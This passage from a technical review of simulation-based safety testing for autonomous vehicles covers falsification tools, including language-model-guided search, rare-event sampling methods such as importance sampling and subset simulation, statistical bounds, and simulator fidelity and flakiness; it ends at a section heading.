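*Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) searches for states the system has not yet reached. Its coverage score places a bell curve around each state reached in a test and measures the area under the outline of all the curves. Two states far apart score about 2. Adding a third state close to one of them raises the score to about 2.6 instead of 3, because much of its curve overlaps its neighbour's.

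Coverage Explorer builds a surrogate from earlier runs, picks a target in a little-explored area and calculates inputs that should steer the system there. Sheikhi and Bak compared it with random testing and S-TaLiRo, using the same number of tests for each. The average scores over ten rounds were:

| | Simple car model | ACAS Xu (neural network for drones) | Automatic transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
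| Coverage Explorer | 2,450 | 5,500 | 490 |
| Random testing | 300 | 2,300 | 190 |
| S-TaLiRo | 10 | 64 | 360 |

The comparison with random testing is fair and the gain is large. The comparison with S-TaLiRo is much less informative, because S-TaLiRo searches for violations and the table has no count of them. For the car model, Sheikhi and Bak gave S-TaLiRo the stand-in requirement that neither coordinate ever be zero. The car starts at the origin, so every run violates this requirement immediately and the search has no information to guide it.

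### Language models in the search

In all ten of its attempts in the 2026 competition, GLLMPro's first simulation broke the 120 mph limit. GLLMPro gives a language model the requirement, the names of the inputs and the robustness values so far, and asks it for new inputs. A person who saw the words "throttle" and "speed" would also start with full throttle.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, which also shows the language model how the outputs changed during each run and the moment that determined the robustness value. They compared it with the previous year's entrants, whose results appear in Khandait, Lyu and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (2025). LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements, although it was limited to 100 simulations instead of 1,500. On six of them, it found a failure on the first simulation every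 time.

Names explain part of this success. With a small model and inputs that were numbered instead of named, the tool needed 25 simulations on average to break the 120 mph limit, and one attempt in ten failed to break it. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues added the names and the requirement, the average fell to 1.4. But on one of the six requirements, the version without names also succeeded on the first simulation every time, possibly because the model's usual first guess happened to violate that requirement. The benchmarks are also public, so the training data may have included some of the answers, and the experiment with names can't distinguish recall from reasoning.

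The advantage disappears on other problems. For a neural network that controls the position of a magnet, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 39 simulations on average. The main version also took about 82 seconds per simulation on the transmission model, so it is most useful when the simulator is slow. Larger language models generally did better, and both tools used models from 2025, so newer ones might narrow these gaps.

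Language models can also write whole scenarios. Zheng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn the Texas traffic handbook into scenario descriptions, which they checked in several stages and converted into tests for the CARLA driving simulator. In the tests, one driving system ran a stop sign, another hit the vehicle in front, and a third did not respond to a pedestrian crossing the road.

None of these projects published the share of generated tests that were valid. GLLMPro discards malformed, repeated and out-of-range proposals before simulation, and the competition doesn't count them, so each counted simulation may follow several rejected proposals. Checking a list of numbers against their permitted ranges is easy, but a written scenario can run without errors and still misrepresent the rule. If a stop sign faces the wrong road, for instance, a car that correctly drives on is counted as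 a failure. Without the number of invalid scenarios, a reader can't tell how much human checking each fault found required.

### Where the search gets stuck

Suppose the search varies the moment when the pedestrian steps out. At 2 seconds, the car's closest distance to her is 2.4 metres, and stepping out slightly earlier or later makes it larger. At 4 seconds the distance is 8 metres, but at 6 seconds a parked van hides her and the car passes within half a metre. A search that starts near 2 seconds and accepts only changes that reduce the distance will stop at 2.4 metres, a local minimum. Annealing, restarts and Bayesian optimisation make it easier to escape, but none guarantees an escape within a fixed number of simulations.

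When a requirement mixes units, its robustness value can hide progress towards a failure. In the engine requirement, this value is the larger of two numbers: how far the engine exceeds 3,000 rpm, and how far the car stays below 50 mph. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car at 45 mph, the numbers are 400 and 5, so the robustness value is 400. Raising the car's peak speed to 52 mph changes the second number to −2, but the robustness value is still 400. ForeSee was designed to avoid comparing quantities in different units.

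Learned perception causes a harder problem. Suppose the car brakes whenever its detector gives the pedestrian a score of at least 0.5, and always stops 3 metres away:

| Light | Detector score | Closest distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 lux | 0.90 | 3.0 m | +1.0 |
| 10 lux | 0.70 | 3.0 m | +1.0 |
| 5 lux | 0.52 | 3.0 m | +1.0 |
| 4 lux | 0.49 | 0 m | −2.0 |

The detector gets steadily closer to missing the pedestrian, but the robustness value stays flat until the car hits her. On the flat part, 5 lux and 20 lux give the same value, so a guided search does no better than guessing. The transmission model has similar plateaus because gears change in whole steps. LLM-Falsifier found no violations of two of the four gear requirements in any attempt. FReaK, a tool that searches a surrogate model, found violations of both in fewer than nine simulations on average.

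A tester with access to the network's output can add the detector's score to the objective. The score's margin above 0.5 falls from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.02 in the table, which steers the search towards darker scenes. A low score does not always lead to a collision, because the detector may recover in the next frame. The tester still has to use the distance to the pedestrian to judge whether the run failed.

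### What it means when a search finds nothing

In one of the competition's problems, a neural network controls a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay within a narrow band for five seconds. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool that reported a result on the problem that year found a violation. The tools' failure to find one did not show that the controller was safe.

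Uniform random sampling supports a statistical conclusion even when it finds no failures. In ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each, it found no input that broke the 120 mph limit. By the rule of three, 15,000 simulations without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.02% of the possible inputs fail. This is consistent with failures occurring only very close to full throttle with no braking. But a driver can press the pedal to the floor on any day, and uniform samples don't follow the operational profile, so the 0.02% bound doesn't limit the failure rate in use.

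A guided search normally gives no upper limit on the failure rate, because it chooses each run in response to earlier ones. Of 1,500 runs, 1,400 might explore the same local minimum, where the system doesn't fail. Even if no run fails, the tester can't apply the rule of three to all 1,500 and claim a failure rate of at most 0.2%.

Because an optimiser searches the hardest cases, finding no failure could be stronger evidence than the same result from random testing, but the tester would need to know how often the search finds failures that exist. The competition suggests that this is difficult to know. ForeSee broke the 120 mph limit in eight attempts out of ten but never broke the pacemaker requirement, so its success on one problem was a poor guide to its success on the next.

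Part-X, another search tool, does attempt to bound the share of inputs that fail, using a statistical model fitted between the tested points. Its results in 2026 cast doubt on these bounds. For a requirement on how long the car stays in second gear, the upper bound was zero, although Part-X itself found failures in all ten attempts. Random sampling took 74 simulations on average to find a failure, which implies that about 1.3% of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues published the bounds without analysing them in depth.

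A tester can get both kinds of evidence by splitting the budget. In the crossing example, the tester might run 1 million encounters drawn from real use and another 100,000 chosen by a search. If the search finds a collision, the tester has a fault to investigate, even if all the random encounters passed. If neither finds one, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in a million, the same as without the search.

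## The computing cost of rare failures, and sampling methods that reduce it

To measure the failure rate instead of just putting an upper limit on it, the tester has to run enough encounters for the car to fail many times. Running them in a simulator avoids injuries but requires paying for the computing.

### What plain simulation costs

If one processor needs 10 seconds for each encounter in the crossing example, running every combination of the listed conditions would take about 348,000 processor-years, which is infeasible.

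Drawing encounters at random from the operational profile is much cheaper. If the car fails with probability p, the tester runs n encounters and divides the number of failures by n. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np)

A relative error of 10% requires enough runs to expect 100 failures. At one failure in 10 million encounters, that means a billion runs, or 317 processor-years at 10 seconds per run. A thousand processors would finish in about four months. If the next release has half the failure rate, reaching the same relative error takes twice as long.

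Ten seconds per run is optimistic for commercial software. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a self-driving truck. Their 2,000 plain runs took 26 hours, or 47 seconds each, on a rented graphics processor that cost $1.20 an hour. At that speed and price, a billion runs would take 1,500 years of processor time and cost about $16 million.

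Simulating busy traffic takes longer still. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 test drives in 936 hours on several 36-core machines, or more than nine minutes per drive. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports about 3,500 drives for the same number of hours. It is hard to say how much simulation companies run for each release. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that the details of company testing are largely closed to the public.

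### Weighting the runs

Importance sampling draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur in use, then counts each failure for less to compensate. Let P(x) be the probability of encounter x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is

estimated failure probability = (1/n) × sum of P(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

Encounter x comes up in a fraction q(x) of the runs, and a failure in it counts with weight P(x)/q(x), so it contributes P(x) on average. Adding these contributions over all the encounters in which the car fails gives the true failure probability. This works for any q that is above zero wherever the car can fail.

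The choice of q determines how much the estimate varies from one test campaign to the next. Its variance is

variance = (average of the squared weights − p²) / n

where a run that passes has a weight of zero. Take again the car that fails when two conditions both have values found in only 1 of every 3,162 encounters. The tester makes each value appear in half the runs, so a quarter of the runs fail. Each failure has a weight of (2/3,162)², or 4 in 10 million, and a quarter of that is the true rate of 1 in 10 million. The relative error falls to 10% after only 300 runs, which take 50 minutes.

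That tester knew which two conditions mattered. Suppose instead that all 20 conditions have a value this rare, and the tester makes each rare value appear in half the runs. A quarter of the runs still fail, but the 18 irrelevant conditions now affect the weights too. Each doubles the average squared weight, so together they multiply it by 2¹⁸, or about 262,000. The tester would need around 100 million runs, only ten times fewer than with plain sampling.

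The ideal q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in use. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. The tester can't construct this distribution without already knowing p, but can approach it in steps.

### Moving towards the failures in steps

The cross-entropy method starts from the natural distribution and repeatedly shifts it:

1. Draw a batch of encounters from the current distribution and simulate them.
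2. Pick out the most dangerous 10%.
3. Fit a new distribution to these, giving each the weight P(x)/q(x) so that the fit favours encounters that are likely in real use.
4. Repeat until the most dangerous 10% are all failures. Then fit once more, draw a final batch and compute the weighted estimate.

Suppose a single number describes how difficult an encounter is. In real use it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car fails above 5.2, which happens once in 10 million encounters. With large batches, the method would proceed like this:

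| Round | Mean of the sampling distribution | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5.2 (failure) |
| Final batch | 5.4 | |

More than half of the runs in the final batch fail, and about 600 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. Including the four earlier batches of 1,000 runs each, the calculation takes 13 hours instead of 317 years.

Subset simulation breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities, without using weights. In the same example, the tester runs 1,000 natural encounters and keeps the 100 most difficult, which are those above about 1.3. Small random changes to these produce 1,000 new encounters. The software rejects any change that takes the difficulty back below 1.3, and accepts the others at a rate that keeps the new encounters in their natural proportions. The tester then keeps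 the 100 most difficult of these and repeats the process, raising the cut-off through 2.3, 3.1, 3.7, 4.3 and 4.8 to 5.2. Each of the seven steps has a probability of one in ten, so the probability of an encounter above 5.2 is about one in 10 million.

These 7,000 runs give a relative error of about 25%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 44,000 runs, or five days. Both figures are valid only if the new encounters are independent of the ones they came from. In practice, the new encounters resemble the originals, which makes the error larger.

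### Speed-ups on driving software

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the cross-entropy method to control the traffic around a simulated car on two kilometres of I-80 in California. Neural networks trained on videos of real traffic drive the five other vehicles. The method can change these vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles, which are described by about 500 numbers in total. A run counts as dangerous if the time to collision ever falls below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds.

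O'Kelly and colleagues' method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. They also claim a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over driving on real roads, but most of that comes from running the simulator faster than real time.

The modest gain shrinks or disappears once the learning runs are counted. For a car that steered by lidar (laser ranging), 100,000 plain runs gave a standard error of 14 in a million at the strictest threshold, and 100,000 weighted runs gave 9 in a million. But learning where to sample had taken another 500,000 runs. The formula for plain sampling gives an error of about 4.5 in a million for the same total of 600,000 runs. For a car that steered by camera, the learning took only 20,000 runs and was worthwhile.

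In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues limited how often the weights multiply. Their surrounding vehicles drive naturally nearly all the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one chosen vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, and the weight changes only then. This keeps the weight manageable even on a long drive. The network also learns only from the critical moments, which meant discarding more than 99% of the time steps in the training data.

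The next table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence:

| Setting | Plain tests | Weighted tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
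| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The highway result is the most convincing because Feng and colleagues checked it by running 234 million plain tests and 3.15 million weighted ones. The crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that the software added to its view. Driving 25 million plain tests there was not feasible, so the much larger speed-ups were not checked this way. The counts of weighted tests also exclude the computing used to train the traffic, although the same trained traffic worked for a second driving model without adjustment.

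These experiments varied only the traffic and the road, so the calculation left out lighting, rain and clothing, which matter a great deal to a camera network.

Liu has since turned the method into a proposed third-party driving test. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the average for human drivers. *TeraSim* reports 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for the same system, but its simulator gave the planner the true positions of all other road users, so the test did not assess perception.

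A system that crashes once every 330 miles doesn't need a rare-event method, because 33,000 miles of plain simulation would be enough to estimate its crash rate with a relative error of 10%. The result shows that outsiders can run the test, but not that the speed-up holds for software as safe as a human driver.

Warner and colleagues came closer to that case. In 2,000 plain runs of the truck software, another vehicle cut in and random errors distorted the truck's measurement of its position, but no collision occurred. They then tried adaptive stress testing and a method that trains a generative network on the most dangerous 30% of each batch, much as the cross-entropy method does. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 95% of 300 runs, and the generative network in 3%. But adaptive stress testing tended to repeat a single pattern of errors, while the generative network found collisions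 that were more varied and far more probable. Neither percentage is a failure rate, because Warner and colleagues did not weight the collisions to estimate one.

### The natural distribution has to be right

Every weight contains P(x), the probability of the encounter in real use. If the traffic model makes pedestrians step out from behind vans a tenth as often as they really do, the estimated rate of that kind of collision is ten times too low, and adding runs does not correct it. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies such biases in existing simulations of dangerous traffic, both in how road users behave and in how often situations occur. It proposes guiding the simulated traffic with records of real crashes in similar scenes.

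*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes dropping P(x) and measuring what volume of the possible scenarios is dangerous. This removes the need for traffic data, but the volume does not measure how often a car will crash. A car that fails in one common combination of conditions will crash more often than a car that fails in a hundred combinations that almost never occur, even though its dangerous volume is smaller.

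### A failure mode the sampling never reaches

Suppose the car in the crossing example fails in two ways. It hits a pedestrian in black on a wet road in 4 of every 100 million encounters, and a pedestrian wearing reflective strips under dim street lights in 6 of every 100 million. Together these add up to the true rate of 1 in 10 million. In the first kind of encounter, the car stops later and later as conditions get worse, so the cross-entropy method can follow the trend. The method has no trend to follow in the second kind, because the car stops in good time until the detector misses the pedestrian.

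The sampling therefore settles on black clothing and wet roads. If half of the final runs fail, each with a weight of 8 in 100 million, the estimate after 10,000 runs is 4 in 100 million, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 4.1. The true figure is 10 in 100 million, and more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

In theory, the estimate is still unbiased if the sampling gives the reflective strips any chance of appearing. If that chance were one in a trillion per run, a failure of this kind would have a weight of 60,000. One such failure among the 10,000 runs would raise the estimated failure probability to 6, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The average estimate over endless repetitions of the campaign would be correct, but almost every real campaign would produce an estimate of 4 in 100 million.

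*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) considers a simple case with two failure regions, one at each end of a bell curve. It proves that if the tester samples around only one of them, the estimate converges on the probability of that region alone, and the error calculated from the runs looks small.

They also measured the effect in a two-dimensional example with a known answer. A cross-entropy search with a single bell curve gave estimates about 50% too low, even though the relative error it calculated was mostly below 5%. Estimates from a form of subset simulation were 30% to 40% too low. Using two bell curves in the cross-entropy search fixed the problem, but nobody knows how many the search needs for real driving software.

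The same thing may have happened to O'Kelly and colleagues. For the camera-driven car, their weighted estimates were below the plain ones at all four thresholds they report. The largest gap was between a weighted estimate of 19 dangerous runs in 100,000 and a plain estimate of 43, a difference of two and a half standard errors. The four comparisons share the same runs, so this could be chance, but a missed failure mode would produce the same pattern. Feng and colleagues did see an underestimate. When they trained their traffic on data from its own latest behaviour, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They fixed this by using the same behaviour to collect training data throughout.

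Mixing in some natural encounters gives limited protection. If a tenth of the runs follow the natural distribution, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected failure can't badly distort the estimate. But the tester would still wait 167 million runs, or 53 processor-years, for the first failure involving reflective strips. If the tester doesn't know where the failures are, only the natural runs limit the probability of failures the sampling has missed, and by the rule of three that limit falls slowly.

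### Returning an upper limit instead

Arief and colleagues propose a method that errs on the safe side. It requires every condition to have a harder and an easier direction, and it assumes that a car that fails in one encounter also fails in every encounter that is at least as hard in all respects. They call this assumption orthogonal monotonicity.

Under that assumption, one passed run rules out failure in every easier encounter. If the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead at 5 lux, it will also stop for anyone who steps out further away in better light. After many runs, the encounters ruled out form a region where the car can't fail. The method counts everything outside that region as a failure, including encounters the car would handle, so the total can't leave out a failure mode.

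The boxes have a jagged outline, which makes the remaining region hard to sample. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate failures from passes, and adjust its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the cleared boxes. An optimiser then finds the most probable point in each part of the remaining region, and importance sampling covers all these points. In the two-dimensional example, the network reduced the number of points from 64 to 2. The resulting upper limits were never below the true value, and were up to 100 times tighter than limits calculated from the boxes alone.

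The guarantee depends on requirements that are hard to meet for a learned component. The tester has to know the natural distribution, and its extremes have to be rare enough, as they are in a bell curve. Most importantly, failures have to be monotone, meaning that a system that passes under a harder condition also passes under easier ones. The Subaru that Kidd and Spivey tested passed with reflective strips in the dark but once failed at 10 lux, so a tester who treated darkness as the harder condition would have wrongly concluded that the car would pass at 10 lux. The method also needs each encounter to have a fixed outcome, but the Subaru's results varied between trials with the same specification.

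The boxes also shrink quickly as the number of conditions grows. Suppose the system passes an encounter that is harder than 90% of real ones in each of 20 independent conditions. This rules out failure only in encounters that are easier in all 20, which make up 12% of real encounters. With this many conditions, the upper limit could be valid but far too high to be useful.

### Skipping runs

Another way to save computing is to predict which runs will pass and skip them. The classifiers in Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues' study of simulated lane-keeping are meant for this. However, the best ones need data from the drive itself, so at least part of each run must still be simulated. The study also used roads that software had designed to push the car out of its lane. A classifier that detects failures on such roads may miss the one natural encounter in 10 million that ends in a collision.

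Ling and Menzies (2021), in *What Not to Test (for Cyber-Physical Systems)*, look for the smallest set of tests that detects the same faults as the full set. They use artificial faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus in the control software. Their program picks the tests 80 to 360 times faster than an earlier one, in seconds instead of hours. It doesn't speed up the simulations, and it needs data from running the full set first. The saving comes when engineers reuse the smaller set, for example to retest the system after an update. The experiment also left out all artificial faults that none of the original tests detected. The smaller set may be as good as the full one at finding the other faults, but it can't be expected to find those the full set missed.

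In a list claim, a skipped case is left off the list of cases that passed. Skipping weakens a rate claim more. Suppose a tester draws a million encounters from real use, a classifier predicts that 990,000 will pass, and the tester runs only the other 10,000, all of which pass. By the rule of three, fewer than 3 in 10,000 encounters of this second kind end in failure. Since they make up 1% of all encounters, they add at most 3 failures per million to the overall rate, the same limit that running the full million would have given for them.

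But the tester still has no upper limit on the failure rate among the skipped encounters. To get one, the tester could also run a random 10,000 of them. If they all pass, the limit for that group is 3 in 10,000. Because the group makes up nearly all of real use, the overall limit is then about 100 times weaker than the one from a million runs. Testers can recover the stronger limit only by running most of the encounters that the classifier was supposed to let them skip.

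## How faithful the simulator is, and what its errors do to the result

The failure rates estimated so far in the crossing example are all for a simulated car. Engineers call the difference between a system's behaviour in the simulator and in the real world the simulation gap, or reality gap. Because of this gap, a simulated test can produce failures that never happen on the road, which engineers can discover by repeating the test on a track. It can also miss real failures, which are harder to discover because testers have little reason to repeat a test that passed.

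### Where the gap comes from

The simulator must render images for a network that takes camera input. Birchler and colleagues say that simulators reproduce reflections, refraction, textures, and the noise and delay of real sensors badly. Testers can measure the effect by comparing the network's outputs on real and rendered images of the same scene. If the simulator renders a wet road without reflections, the test cannot reveal failures in which glare keeps the network from detecting a pedestrian. If it renders clothing too smoothly, the network may miss pedestrians in simulation that it would detect on the road. Simulations that bypass perception, as in the *TeraSim* test of Autoware, cannot reveal any perception failures.

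Vehicle physics determines where the car stops. Many simulators use a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel that never slip. Testers check such a model by driving the same manoeuvre in simulation and with a real car, then comparing the paths. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 8.8 metres, but if a wet road allows only 5 m/s², it needs 12.3 metres. A simulator that assumes 7 m/s² on that wet road misses every collision with a pedestrian standing between those two distances.

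Simulated drivers and pedestrians follow a script, a set of rules or a model fitted to recorded traffic. Testers check them by comparing their speeds, gaps and crossing decisions with those in real recordings. If simulated pedestrians always wait for the car, the tests miss collisions with people who don't, and if they never look up, the tests report collisions that a real person would have avoided by stepping back.

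Timing errors are easy to overlook. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which the simulator updates the scene in small steps and exchanges sensor data and driving commands with the software at each step. Simulated time can stop while the network calculates. On the road, a car at 40 km/h travels another 2.2 metres before it starts to brake if the network needs 0.2 seconds. Testers can measure this delay on the car's own computer and add it to the simulation.

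### The same tests on a model car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same tests on a real 1:16 scale car and on a simulated copy of it. The real car had a camera and drove at up to 5 km/h around an 11-metre track with no traffic. They reproduced the track and the camera's settings in the simulator, and tested three neural networks that steer from camera images. Each network drove 50 laps on the real track and 50 in the simulator without leaving the track.

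On these ordinary laps, the steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the real world, but the paths differed, with the real car turning more sharply and correcting itself more often. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have missed this difference. Stocco and colleagues suggest that it arises because real images are noisier and real steering responds with a delay, which their simulator left out.

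They then altered the camera images in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and changed brightness, each at five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 conditions, and the car drove one lap in each world under every condition. The table counts the laps it finished without leaving the track:

| Change to the images | In simulation | On the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 15 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Blur | 21 of 75 | 13 of 75 |
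| Weather effects | 4 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Brightness, contrast or colour | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Compression or distortion | 30 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| All | 88 of 285 | 79 of 285 |

The totals are close, at 31% and 28%, because larger differences in both directions partly cancel out. A simulator can therefore predict the overall pass rate well and still be wrong about which conditions are dangerous. Stocco and colleagues also scored how badly each lap went. The score was the same in simulation and on the real car for 58% of the conditions, worse on the real car for 27%, and worse in simulation for 15%. In a separate analysis, the real car failed in 25 of 86 conditions that the car had passed in simulation.

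The simulator does not account for all of these differences. Stocco and colleagues trained each network separately on real and on simulated images, so the real and simulated cars ran different versions of it. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because they ran only one lap per condition.

Adversarial images gave the opposite result. The attack adds a fixed pattern to the camera images to push the car in one direction. The lap went worse in 16 of 36 conditions in simulation and in none on the real car, perhaps because noise in real images disrupts the pattern. Stocco and colleagues conclude that testers can run such attacks only in simulation, but one track and one kind of attack are limited evidence for that.

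They had more success predicting which simulated passes would fail on the real car. They ran each network repeatedly on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of its answers to measure its uncertainty. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 simulated passes on the real car would have found 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours. In the four failures it would have missed, the car left the track and did not recover.

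### Comparing two simulators

Hardware tests are slow, so many researchers compare simulators with each other instead. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both simple and detailed simulations. The simple simulators gave the driving software the true positions of other road users and used simplified physics, which made them about two to four times faster. In one scenario, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, and a run failed if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

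The two simulators gave the same verdict on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. When the verdicts differed, the less detailed simulator had usually missed a failure. In a test where another car cuts in, six searches in the less detailed simulator, with about 600 tests each, produced no failure that also occurred in the detailed one. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures with about half as many tests.

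Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the two simulators would agree, and ran a scenario in the faster one only if the classifier predicted agreement. In the same search time, this found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone. However, when they reran a sample of the tests that had passed in the faster simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for a highway scenario. The tool is therefore useful for finding failures, but a tester who needs a failure rate can't assume that tests passed in the faster simulator would also pass in the detailed one. The detailed simulator also differs from the real world, and this experiment did not measure by how much.

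Some researchers trust a simulation result more when a second simulator reproduces it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes this approach using a pair of simulators called "digital siblings". It helps against errors that only one simulator has. But if neither models dirt on the camera lens, they will agree and both be wrong, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

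### Runs that differ when repeated

A test is flaky if its result changes between runs although neither the test nor the software has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated randomly generated tests in five set-ups based on the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the set-up and the requirement, 1% to 74% of the tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In one test, the car avoided a bicycle in the first run and hit it in the second, and both runs looked realistic. In another, the car usually drove normally but once veered off the road for no apparent reason, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building.

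Flakiness also makes the scores that guide a search unreliable. These scores, such as the closest distance to another car, varied notably between runs in 4% to 68% of the tests. When Amini and colleagues ran each test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than when they ran each test once.

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 128 five-minute scenarios ten times each in CARLA. In 31.3% of them, the number of traffic violations differed between runs, although the driving network was deterministic. At one four-way stop, the car sometimes passed safely and sometimes got stuck, hit another car or caused several collisions. None of the tests they ran in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, was flaky, so a simulator can be perfectly repeatable because it leaves out much of the world.

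*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) traces the variation between runs of the same test to rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which parallel tasks run, changes in network response time, and message delays between programs. Each difference is tiny, but the closed loop can amplify it over a long run.

Engineers need to know whether variation between runs comes from the simulator or from the system being tested. Valle and colleagues studied one example of each. For an elevator dispatcher, the simulator was deterministic, but the dispatching software used a randomised search to assign elevators. The software will vary just as much in a real building, so testers should keep that variation. For a small wheeled robot, most of the variation came from the simulator and the computer running it, and may not occur in the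 real world.

They wanted to shorten failing tests so that engineers could find the cause. Their method builds on delta debugging, which works as follows:

1. Split the failing test into parts.
2. Run each part alone, and run the test without each part.
3. If a shorter version still fails, continue with that version. Otherwise, split the test more finely.
4. Stop when removing any single part makes the failure disappear.

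With a flaky test, one run can't show whether a shorter version still fails, so Valle and colleagues repeated runs and compared the failures statistically. The shortened tests reproduced the original failure more often than the full tests did. The median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the robot's three circuits and above 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that a shorter run leaves less time for random differences to build up. The method also keeps only the versions that reproduce the failure, which probably explains part of the improvement.

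Flakiness makes it especially hard to compare two releases. If a test fails in 30% of runs with either release and engineers run it once for each, there is a 21% chance that the old release passes and the new one fails, and they would probably blame the update. Flakiness affects failure-rate estimates less, because a tester who draws a new encounter for every run averages over the variation, so the result is still a valid estimate of how often the simulated car fails.

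Discarding flaky tests can remove some of the most informative cases, because a test that the car sometimes passes and sometimes fails is often one it can barely handle. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky and were left out of the dataset. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that detect flaky tests fairly accurately from a single run, so testers could keep these tests and reserve repeat runs for them.

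### Replays, reconstructed scenes and learned world models

Engineers can reduce the gap by building simulations from recordings of real drives. The simplest method replays the recorded sensor data to a new software release and compares its decisions with those of the old release. The images are real, but the test is open-loop, meaning the new release's decisions don't change what it sees. If it brakes earlier than the old release did, the recording still shows the view from where the car was during the original drive.

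To close the loop, the simulator has to move the car and redraw the scene from its new position. But road users replayed from the recording don't react to what the car now does. If the new release brakes earlier than the recorded car did, a replayed driver behind it keeps to the recorded path and may cause a collision that a real driver might have avoided. A replayed pedestrian who stopped because the old car did not yield will also stop when the new car yields, so the test doesn't show what she would have done next.

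Redrawing the scene requires a three-dimensional reconstruction from the recorded sensor data. Birchler and colleagues describe Surrealist, which does this for drones by replicating a real flight and its surroundings, then searching for harder versions. Stocco and colleagues explain that Waymo's SurfelGAN produces realistic sensor data without anyone building the virtual scene by hand. A reconstruction is most reliable near the recorded path. If the simulated car moves far enough to expose the area behind a parked van, the software has to infer what was there.

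A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will measure next, given what the car does. It can generate new scenes, and it learns from data how rain looks and how pedestrians hesitate, so nobody has to write rules for them. In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and lidar data together.

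A world model trained on recordings is least reliable where data are rare, and corner cases are rare by definition. If a fleet has recorded 10 million encounters and a combination of conditions occurs once in 10 million, the training data contain one example on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Engineers usually check a world model by comparing its predictions with recordings held out of training, but corner cases are just as rare in those recordings, so ordinary driving determines the average score. A network trained on a lot of general video may still generate a convincing scene of an event the fleet has never recorded, but engineers can't tell whether the scene is right without measurements from such an event.

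### From a simulated failure rate to a real one

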